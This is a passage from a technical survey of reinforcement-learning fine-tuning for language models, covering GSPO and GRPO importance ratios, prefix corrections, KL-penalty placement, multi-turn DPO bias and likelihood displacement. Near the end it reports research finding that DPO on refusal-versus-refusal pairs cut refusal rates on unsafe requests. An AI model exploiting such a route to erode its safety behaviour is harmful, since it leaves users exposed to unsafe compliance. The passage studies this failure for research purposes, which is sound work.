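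s(y) = ( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO multiplies the response's advantage by s(y), gives every token in the response the same weight, and clips or keeps the response as a whole.

The argument about single samples isn't convincing. An importance weight can be correct on average even if each distribution supplies only one sample, because the averaging takes place over many responses. GSPO's ratio isn't the exact one either. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.001, the exact ratio of the response is 2.72 but s(y) is only 1.001. The two-token language shows the same thing on a smaller scale:

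| Response | Token ratios | Exact ratio | First-order approximation | GSPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.6 and 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.55 |
| AB | 1.6 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| BA | 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| BB | 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

The GSPO paper explains that without the exponent, changes in a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits. In practice, GSPO's ratio is more useful for deciding which responses to discard. The paper set GSPO's limits at 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. In the 1,000-token example, GRPO would keep every token, but GSPO would discard the whole response if its advantage were positive, because 1.001 is above 1.0004. GSPO's upper limit allows an exact ratio of up to about 1.49 for a response of that length, and up to about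 55 for one of 10,000 tokens.

The GSPO team compared the two methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with four updates per batch. GSPO had higher training rewards and did better on mathematics and programming benchmarks for the same amount of computation. It did so even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, which the team takes as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. After a single update, about 10 per cent of the experts chosen for the same response had changed. This made individual token ratios vary widely but had much less effect on the probability of the whole response, so only GRPO needed Routing Replay to converge. The team later used GSPO to train Qwen3 models.

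In *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, Min, Liu and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences between GRPO and GSPO. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were 39.7 for GRPO and 39.3 for GSPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 53.1 and 53.6 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO led by about 0.6 points. The researchers' own method mixes token and sequence ratios, giving the token ratio more weight where the policy is uncertain. On the largest model, it beat GRPO by 4.9 points and GSPO by 4.3.

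*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) uses a unit between the token and the response. It splits each response where the policy was most uncertain about the next token and calculates one ratio for each segment. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, HISPO averaged 8.3 per cent accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 5.8 for GSPO and 4.6 for GRPO. Its responses were also longer, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown the segments caused the improvement.

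### A token's weight depends on its prefix

Several papers from 2026 argue that neither GRPO nor GSPO uses the right weight. An update at token t should reflect how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the text as well as how likely it is to choose the token. The correct weight is therefore the product of all the ratios up to and including token t:

ρₜ = ∏_{i≤t} π(yᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(yᵢ|sᵢ)

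In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that this weight gives the correct gradient on average if each token has its own true advantage. The ratios of later tokens are unnecessary because, given the text so far, their product averages one. In the two-token language, the first A has a ratio of 1.6. The exact whole-response ratios of AA and AB are 2.4 and 0.8, which also average 1.6, so using them for the first token would only add noise.

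Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive the same weight and calculate how its variance grows. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the variance of ρₜ is

exp(tσ²) − 1

With σ = 0.05, this is 0.28 after 100 tokens, 11 after 1,000 and about 70 billion after 10,000. The theoretically correct weight can therefore be useless in practice.

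| Weight for token t | Method | Correct on average? | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own ratio | GRPO | No | Low |
| Product over the whole response | Exact response ratio | Yes | Grows exponentially with response length |
| Geometric mean over the response | GSPO | No | Very low |
| Product over the prefix | CTPO | Yes, given true token advantages | Grows exponentially with position |
| Geometric mean over the prefix | TAPO | No | Shrinks with position |

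CTPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't meet the condition in the fourth row. It avoids training a critic by giving every token the whole response's advantage, as GRPO does. That advantage also depends on later tokens, which the old policy generated and the prefix ratio doesn't correct for. In the two-token language, CTPO would evaluate an initial A using the old policy's continuations, whose average reward is 1.24, although the current policy's would average 1.52. With a single reward for the response, only the full product corrects for both earlier and later tokens.

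### Results with prefix corrections

CTPO limits the noise by clipping ρₜ. The clipping range widens with the square root of the token's position, in line with the growth Zhang and colleagues measured in the spread of log ρₜ. Cai and colleagues' method, TAPO, replaces the product with its geometric mean and narrows the clipping range as the response gets longer. Both teams compared their methods with GRPO and GSPO on four mathematics competitions.

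| Model and team | GRPO | GSPO | Prefix method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 (CTPO) |
| Qwen3-14B, Zhang and colleagues | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 (CTPO) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Cai and colleagues | 11.1 | 12.2 | 14.6 (TAPO) |
| Qwen3-4B, Cai and colleagues | 24.2 | 24.6 | 29.5 (TAPO) |
| Qwen3-8B, Cai and colleagues | 27.7 | 35.1 | 41.0 (TAPO) |

(The two teams' scores aren't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues let their models run Python code.)

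The prefix methods have the highest average in every row, but the prefix ratio may not be the main reason. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with a fixed clipping range, CTPO's average fell to 55.7, only 0.2 points above GSPO. Nearly all of its lead on that model therefore depended on the clipping rule. A single competition, AIME 2025, accounted for almost two thirds of the lead.

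Cai and colleagues found that the exact product made training highly unstable, and that training still collapsed when they removed extreme ratios. The geometric mean was stable, but it no longer makes the correction their theorem requires. In the 1,000-token example, the correct weight rises from 1.001 at the first token to 2.72 at the last, while TAPO's weight, like GRPO's, stays at 1.001. A token-level method called RIPO came close to TAPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, scoring 40.5 to TAPO's 41.0 in mathematics and 57.2 to 58.6 in programming. TAPO's improvement may come more from stable weights and well-chosen clipping limits than from the prefix correction.

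*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) suggests that the prefix matters mainly when samples are stale. Token ratios often worked well with fresh samples, but after a delay of two training steps they made training unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse.

A partial correction may be the best compromise. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, raises the ratio of the preceding tokens to a power α between zero and one. At α = 0 the method is PPO, and at α = 1 the correction is exact. Siboni tested it on a toy language with four tokens and six-token responses, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. The table gives the error in the estimated improvement for a policy far from the one that generated the samples. It also gives the alignment between the average update and the true gradient, where one means they point the same way.

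| α | Mean squared error | Alignment with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 |
| 1 (exact) | 2.90 | 1, by construction |

More data would not fix PPO's low alignment, because the error is systematic. The exact correction removes this error but makes individual estimates about ten times worse than PPO's. In a training run on a similar task, training with α = 0.1 took 50 iterations to solve the task and PPO took 70. The exact correction was slower than both.

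According to Siboni, the correction helps when the reward stays undecided until late in the response and depends on what came before. On difficult scheduling problems, applying the correction briefly at the start of training sped up learning when the learner reused each batch many times. Keeping the correction throughout training, or using it where clipping already limited the error, did not help and sometimes did harm.

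### Discarding drifted responses

Another option is to keep the token ratios but discard responses whose probabilities have changed too much. Clipping individual tokens doesn't achieve this, because the remaining tokens still follow text that the current policy might rarely write. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop any response whose average token drift exceeds a threshold.

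They justify this with a limit on the error of token ratios. For a response of T tokens, the error is at most

A_max · T² · κ

where A_max is the largest possible advantage and κ is the average, over positions, of the largest KL divergence between the two policies at each position. With 1,000 tokens and κ = 0.0001, the limit is 100 times A_max, which says nothing useful about a reward between 0 and 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of limits that grow with T² and derives tighter ones. These depend on the largest drift at any token, so the method discards whole responses on that basis. The thresholds in *FlashREINFORCE* are between 0.001 and 0.01, far too high for the formula to guarantee anything, so the evidence for the method has to come from training runs.

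A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates on samples about four updates old, and its average score on two AIME competitions rose from 21.7 to 33.7 per cent. Without the drift test, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Masking single tokens instead led to a collapse at around 1,200 updates. A short experiment could easily have missed these failures. The drift test mattered less for a 30-billion-parameter model, where versions with and without it were still training well after 1,000 updates.

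Hu and colleagues also divide each response's loss by its length, which Zheng and colleagues had found harmful. The results may differ because the two groups use different baselines. Hu and colleagues sample one response per prompt and subtract the average reward of the whole batch. If failed responses tend to be longer, adding up the token losses gives failures more total weight than successes. When Hu and colleagues stopped dividing by length, responses grew until 45 per cent of them hit the length limit. Zheng and colleagues compared several responses to the same prompt, which are likely to be closer in length.

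Researchers also disagree about how to limit the ratios. Capping them is a common way to reduce noise, and Zheng and colleagues capped token ratios at 5 in their stability experiments. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such caps weaken the gradient from the affected tokens and add a harmful bias. It also argues that PPO's clipping is too strict with rare tokens. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 changes little but gives a ratio of 2, which exceeds the usual limit, while the much larger rise from 0.5 to 0.59 stays within it.

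### Two places for the KL penalty

The KL penalty raises a similar problem even with fresh samples. Classical RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, while the original GRPO adds it to the loss token by token. These two approaches can have different gradients, even though they look equivalent.

Let k(y) be an estimate of the divergence from one sampled response. The policy affects the average of k(y) in two ways: it determines which responses occur, and it usually appears in the formula for k(y). The full gradient therefore has two parts:

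∇E[ k(y) ] = E[ ∇k(y) ] + E[ k(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the second part of the KL gradient, and adding it to the loss gives only the first. The obvious estimate is the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), known as K1. Its gradient is ∇ log π(y|x), which averages to zero, so the second part is the whole gradient. K1 is therefore correct in the reward. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

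GRPO instead uses an estimate called K3. With r for π_ref/π, K3 is r − 1 − log r. Since r averages one, K3 has the same average as K1, and it usually varies less. But if K3 is in the loss, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. For a single action, the best policy is then

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where r(x, y) is the reward and λ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Take again the three responses that illustrated the closed form, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β = 0.1, the standard objective gives the worst response a probability of about one in 700 million. The swapped penalty leaves it at about 1 per cent.

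For text there is a further complication. A token affects which texts come later, and so which penalties the policy will have to pay. In the two-token language, the optimal policy departs from the reference policy after an A but not after a B. Starting with A therefore leads to an additional penalty of about 0.13 on average at the second token. A penalty in the loss doesn't charge the first token for this, even if it uses the correct gradient for each next-token distribution. Tang and Munos show that the full gradient gives each token its own penalty and all later ones:

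E[ Σₜ ( Σ_{i≥t} log( π(yᵢ|sᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ|sᵢ) ) ) · ∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ) ]

Putting K1 in the reward gives this average gradient, as long as the samples are fresh and neither clipping nor bootstrapping alters it. This classical way of applying the penalty therefore optimises the stated objective. Another estimate, K2, is half the squared log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that putting K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single next-token choice with fresh samples, but summing these losses still omits each token's effect on later penalties.

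Tang and Munos found that the error matters little while the policy stays close to the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a weak penalty, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. K3 in the loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and the full gradient did better still.

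*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared K1 and K3 in both positions by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | No penalty on average; often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient; stable training |

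Using K1 in the reward also produced better models than using K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college science questions, which it hadn't trained on. The Llama model's gains were 16 and 4 per cent. According to the same paper, using either estimate in both the reward and the loss would also give the correct gradient, up to a constant factor.

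None of the four versions is exact when the samples are stale, because the penalty then needs importance ratios too. Shah and colleagues again found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were stable in asynchronous training with responses up to 20 updates old, while the other two were not. Both stable versions also prevented failures that occurred without a KL penalty. K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every task in a final evaluation of models trained on mathematics with a lag of ten updates.

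## Conversations and tool use, where the next state is random

So far, the model has written every token after the prompt, and adding a token to a text has only one possible result. In a conversation, the next state also depends on the user's reply, and for an agent it depends on what a search engine or other tool returns. The same message can get different replies, so the state and action determine only the probabilities of the next state. The derivation of DPO then no longer holds, and its loss can favour the worse of two actions even with unlimited data.

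### The term that no longer vanishes

With random transitions, the value of an action depends on the average value of the states that might follow it. Zhong and colleagues carry this average through the token-level derivation. In the notation used earlier, they get

β Σₜ log( π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(x) + Σₜ ( E[V*(s′)] − V*(sₜ₊₁) )

Here s′ stands for any state that could have followed aₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that did. In ordinary text generation only one state can follow, so the last sum is zero, which gives the DPO loss. When a user or a tool is involved, the sum measures the effect of chance in the replies, and it is positive when they lead to worse states than expected.

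Let L be the opposite of this sum, the good luck in a whole trajectory (the model's messages together with the replies). If people compare finished trajectories by their total reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(τ_w preferred to τ_l) = σ( u + L_w − L_l )

where τ_w and τ_l are the chosen and rejected trajectories and u is the difference in implicit rewards from the DPO loss. DPO leaves out L_w − L_l. Luck averages zero over many attempts at the same actions, but this doesn't rescue the loss, because σ is not a straight line and the average of σ(u + L) is generally not σ(u).

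Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive the same leftover term in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They show that, with at least 90 per cent probability, its size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. The error should therefore be small in a nearly predictable environment.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The safe one always earns 1. The risky one earns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so it earns 3 on average. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective depends on the average rewards and takes the risky action with probability σ(3 − 1), or 0.881.

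Now suppose labellers compare outcomes according to the Bradley–Terry model. A reward of 10 almost always beats a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 beats it 27 per cent of the time. Labellers therefore prefer the risky trajectory to the safe one with a probability of

0.3 · σ(9) + 0.7 · σ(−1) = 0.488

DPO scores only the action, because the model did not write the outcome. Its loss is lowest when the model takes the risky action with a probability of 0.488. Training to that point slightly reduces the average reward, from 2 to 1.98, even though one action is worth three times as much as the other. More labels would not fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong probability.

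In classical RLHF, the reward model takes both the action and its outcome as input, so it can learn separate scores for 10, 1 and 0. Reinforcement learning then samples the risky action many times, averages the scores and reaches the optimum of 0.881. DPO averages preferences instead of rewards, so it counts a win by nine points as one win, regardless of the margin.

A correct reward model is hard to learn here. When one option leads by nine points, labellers prefer the other in only about one comparison in 8,100, so the labels contain little information about whether the lead is nine points or six. But even if the reward model gets the big win's score wrong, RLHF still favours the risky action as long as that score is above 3.3 and the other two scores are right.

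The formula with L also shows that DPO would reach the optimum if the luck were added to its loss. The luck is the difference from the expected result, which is +7 when the risky action pays off and −3 when it fails. At the optimum u is 2, and labellers choose these outcomes over the safe one at rates of exactly σ(2 + 7) and σ(2 − 3). But calculating the luck requires knowing that the risky action is worth 3. A value function provides this sort of estimate, and DPO was designed to avoid it.

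Treating the outcome as part of the model's own response causes the opposite error. DPO then fits a joint distribution over actions and outcomes, as if the model could choose the outcome. If the reference model predicts outcomes at their true rates, the trained model takes the risky action with probability 0.9996. It would still take the risky action more than 99 per cent of the time if the chance of winning were only 5 per cent and the safe action were better.

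| Training | Probability of the risky action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| DPO on the action alone | 0.488 | 1.98 |
| DPO on the action and the outcome | 0.9996 | 3.00 |
| RLHF with a correct reward model | 0.881 | 2.76 |

(The third row has the highest average reward but not the highest objective value, because it departs further from the reference policy than the reward justifies.)

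The example uses large rewards. If they were all a tenth as big, DPO would choose the risky action with probability 0.546 and the optimal probability would be 0.550, because σ is nearly linear over such a small range.

### What training on full trajectories would require

Rafailov and colleagues end *From r to Q* by suggesting that DPO could be extended to branching conversations. They also say their derivations indicate that DPO on an agent's full trajectories could teach it to explore optimally, for instance when it browses the web before answering. But these derivations assume that the chosen token determines the next state. A frozen copy of the web would satisfy this assumption, but a live search engine might not. Zhong and colleagues give a search engine as their example of a random transition.

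The suggestion could still work in a random environment if labellers judged decisions instead of outcomes. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume that people prefer the trajectory with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best available. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to summed optimal advantages. In the version with a KL penalty, which *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also uses, each advantage is the implicit reward of an action. The formula has no term for luck, so the DPO loss on the model's own actions is correct even if the replies are random.

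In the example, a labeller of this kind would choose the risky action 88 per cent of the time, even when it earned nothing. For finished responses without random replies, the two assumptions predict the same choices, because the advantages are just a shaped version of the rewards. Researchers therefore cannot tell from ordinary preference data which assumption will hold once an agent starts using tools.

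The regret assumption has some support. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that summed reward describes human preferences poorly, and that people's choices may reflect regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how researchers can bring people's choices closer to a given preference model. However, many agents learn from automatic checks, and a program that only tests whether the final answer is right can only compare outcomes.

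### Preference methods for several turns

Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a setting where the next state is not random. Their models solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and reading the result. The code determines the result, so the extra term is zero. Their loss, M-DPO, is the DPO loss with the tool's output masked, so that only tokens written by the model contribute to it.

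They trained in rounds on new trajectories from the current models, labelling each trajectory by checking its final answer. A supervised Gemma-1.1 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent accuracy on GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH, a harder set of problems. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH. These gains are over supervised training, so they don't show how much masking contributed.

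Xiong and colleagues say that M-DPO is biased in conversations with a person or another model. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck in each trajectory and adding the estimate to the loss as a margin. This correction works in the safe-and-risky example. They leave it for future work and note that it would blur the distinction between direct methods and classical reinforcement learning.

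Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the objective instead. Their method, DMPO, replaces the KL penalty on each choice with a penalty on the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that an agent encounters. The best occupancy measure is

d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z

Z is now a single constant, instead of a different number for each state. It cancels from the comparison of two trajectories once DMPO also corrects for their lengths. The unknown transition probabilities cancel too, since they are the same under both policies. What remains is the DPO loss with a weight on each turn:

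φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

where t counts turns from zero, T is the number of turns and γ is the discount factor. With γ close to 1, the weights in a five-turn trajectory are about 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

The weak point is that there may be no policy that can produce d*. An agent on a shopping site can choose what to search for, but it can't make the site return the right product more often. Shi, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing environments with several turns, and offer DMPO as a good approximation. But DMPO doesn't correct for luck in the labels. With a single decision the weight is 1, so DMPO is identical to DPO and also chooses the risky action with a probability of 0.488.

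DMPO was tested on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, with expert trajectories as the chosen examples and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. When the rejected attempts included repetitive or meaningless text, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its largest loss was 0.041. With cleaner data, DMPO scored 0.701 on shopping and 0.724 on familiar science tasks, compared with 0.698 and 0.685 for a method that applies DPO in repeated rounds.

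DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's held up. This supports giving late turns less weight when they contain a lot of noise. None of the tests varied how random the environment was, so they don't show whether DMPO does better when replies are random.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) deal with randomness directly, but this means bringing back reinforcement learning. They object to judging each message separately because how good a message is may depend on what comes later. For example, a clarifying question can look worse than an immediate answer until the labeller sees how the user replies and what the assistant does with the information. They therefore have labellers compare entire conversations.

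MTPO first trains a preference model to predict which of two finished conversations is better. The policy then generates pairs of conversations, the preference model compares them, and a critic estimates how each turn affects the chance of winning. Because training keeps sampling new replies, the effect of luck averages out instead of leaving a permanent error in the loss. In small problems where every state has its own table entry, MTPO provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the KL penalties are included.

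A policy can win most comparisons without earning the most reward. The safe action wins 51.2 per cent of comparisons with the risky one, so MTPO without a KL penalty would always choose the safe action. Shani and colleagues also describe a multi-turn version of RLHF that learns a Bradley–Terry reward for the finished conversation and maximises its average. With the correct reward, this version would reach 0.881.

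They tested both methods on conversations in which a teacher model instructs a student model. A large Gemini model supplied the preferences and judged the results. With 3-billion-parameter models, multi-turn RLHF beat RLHF trained on separate turns in 82 per cent of comparisons, and a variant of MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF in 86 per cent. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55 and 71 per cent.

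In a second task, a car dealer tried to get a high price. MTPO trained on preference data earned an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF. Reinforcement learning on the price itself earned about the same as MTPO, at 58.4. DPO was not a baseline in either task. The results are still evidence against a remark by Rafailov and colleagues that classical methods such as PPO do not apply to multi-turn conversations, since MTPO uses the same kind of critic and advantage estimates.

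### A turn as the action

Xiong and colleagues, DMPO and MTPO all treat a turn as one action. A turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds, such as a message to a user or a line of reasoning followed by a tool call. MTPO's critic therefore predicts one value per turn instead of one per token.

Within a turn, only the model's own choices are random, so the optimal policy is the same whether the unit of action is a token or the whole turn. This no longer holds if the unit extends across a reply. Zhong and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem in which chance leads to one of two states, and each state rewards a different action. A policy that chooses its action after observing the state always gets a reward of 1, while one that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance gets 0.5 on average. In a conversation, fixing the sequence in advance would mean writing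 every message before seeing any of the replies.

REINFORCE can still use one advantage for a whole conversation, because the model chooses each message after reading the previous reply. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. Random replies make the estimate noisier but, unlike in DPO, they don't bias it.

The turn can also be the unit for importance ratios. In *Workflow-R1*, Kong, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by calling a series of tools and reading each result before the next call. Their algorithm, GSsPO, gives each turn a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clips or keeps the turn as a whole. Its unit is between those of GRPO, which uses the token, and GSPO, which uses the whole response. The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers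 on four sets of questions.

| Questions | GRPO | GSPO | GSsPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.5 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | 60.0 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Musique | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Natural Questions, with search | 43.0 | 45.7 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA, with search | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA, with search | 45.6 | 45.0 | 46.1 |
| Musique, with search | 20.5 | 20.4 | 21.5 |

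GSsPO beat GRPO in every row and GSPO in all but one, but most of the margins over GSPO were a point or less. With the search tool, GSPO and GSsPO both averaged about 46.1 per cent. Kong and colleagues take the results as evidence that the turn is the best unit. However, GSsPO gives every turn in a response the same advantage, so a useful search gets the same credit as a pointless one. The experiment therefore tests the turn as a unit for ratios and clipping, but not for assigning credit.

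## How the trained policies differ in behaviour

For single-turn responses, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but the models they produce often behave differently. The unit of action, the offline data and the DPO loss could each contribute to this. If a difference occurs even when every response is one token long, the unit of action can't be the cause, because the token and the response are then the same action. If a difference shrinks when the policy also trains on its own samples with the same preference loss, offline data are the likely cause.

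### Why chosen responses become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as that of the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. The margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely.

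Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that likelihoods should fall. Their argument rests on an identity:

E[ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β · KL( π_ref(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

where the average is over the reference policy's responses. Before training, both sides are zero. Once the policy differs from the reference, the right-hand side is negative, so the average implicit reward must have fallen. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the best policy nearly doubles the probability of the best response, yet the average implicit reward is −0.23.

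This average covers all the reference policy's responses, not only the chosen ones. Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument by noting that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so that its output resembles them. In their experiment with this step, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell. Without it, the rewards showed little overall trend, and those of chosen responses stayed above zero.

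Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that it is more realistic to assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. The identity then no longer determines whether the average implicit reward of the chosen responses is positive or negative. In the three-response example, that average under the best policy is −0.02 if β is 1 but +0.09 if β is 2. The identity also gives no reason to expect a 22,000-fold drop, and it has little to do with tokens, since it holds for any policy that moves away from its reference, including one trained with PPO or one that chooses whole responses.

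Falling likelihoods can even be desirable. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the data compare only the first two responses. If the weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and a model that uses these features can infer that the unseen third response is the best. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the third response 98.9 per cent of the time. The second response, which labellers almost always preferred to the first, falls from 33 per cent to 1.1. (The published example has the weights the other way round, which would make the third response the worst.)

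Song and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the data covered 50 of 100 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely. A fall in likelihood is therefore not unique to DPO, and whether it is a sign of failure depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that chosen responses can lose probability to responses with the opposite meaning. They call this loss of probability likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train each model on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Every response was one token long. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen response's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

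| Model | Chosen and rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" and "Never" | From 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" and "Never" | From 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" and "Yes" | From 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" and "No" | From 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |

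The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning. In the other rows, some of the probability moved to tokens that contradict the chosen answer. The unit of action can't explain this, since each response was a single token. Displacement also occurred without supervised fine-tuning, and with IPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a target margin.

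Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model computes its logits. The model represents the preceding text as one vector and each token in the vocabulary as another, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the text's. To widen the margin, training moves the text's vector along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels what their vectors have in common.

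Suppose the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes", and the first coordinate represents negation. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so its negation coordinate is zero. A step of size 3 in this direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 3 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. If the three probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, they become 0.47, 0.001 and 0.53. "No" is now far more likely than "Never", but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

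Longer responses involve a vector for each partial text. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors along the chosen response and H_l the sum along the rejected one. Razin and colleagues propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as a warning sign:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The paper ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, selected 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and trained separate models on each set. In every case, a set with a higher score produced a larger fall in likelihood. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

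The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

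This data came from the model being trained, so data from a different model can't be the cause. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that imitates chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The change in refusal rates therefore depends heavily on how distinct the two responses in each pair are.

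### A penalty that covers only the data

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer an explanation based on the loss. They prove that the DPO loss follows not only from the RLHF objective but also from a second optimisation problem, in which the KL penalty sums over only the responses in the dataset. This penalty does not stop the policy from moving probability to any other response.

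The solution shows why chosen responses become less likely. If the best unseen response has reward r′, the probability of a response in the data changes by a factor of

exp( (r(x, y) − r′)/β − 1 )

If a response and an unseen alternative have equal rewards, the response keeps 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its reference probability. If the alternative's reward is one point higher and β is 0.1, the response keeps about 0.002 per cent. A dataset usually contains two responses per prompt, so a better one almost certainly exists outside it.

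The result does not prove that DPO training reaches this solution, because both solutions minimise the same loss and Pipano and colleagues did not analyse the training process. In their experiments, however, the fall persisted. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on TL;DR for four passes through the data (epochs). Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent became less likely again in each of the next three.

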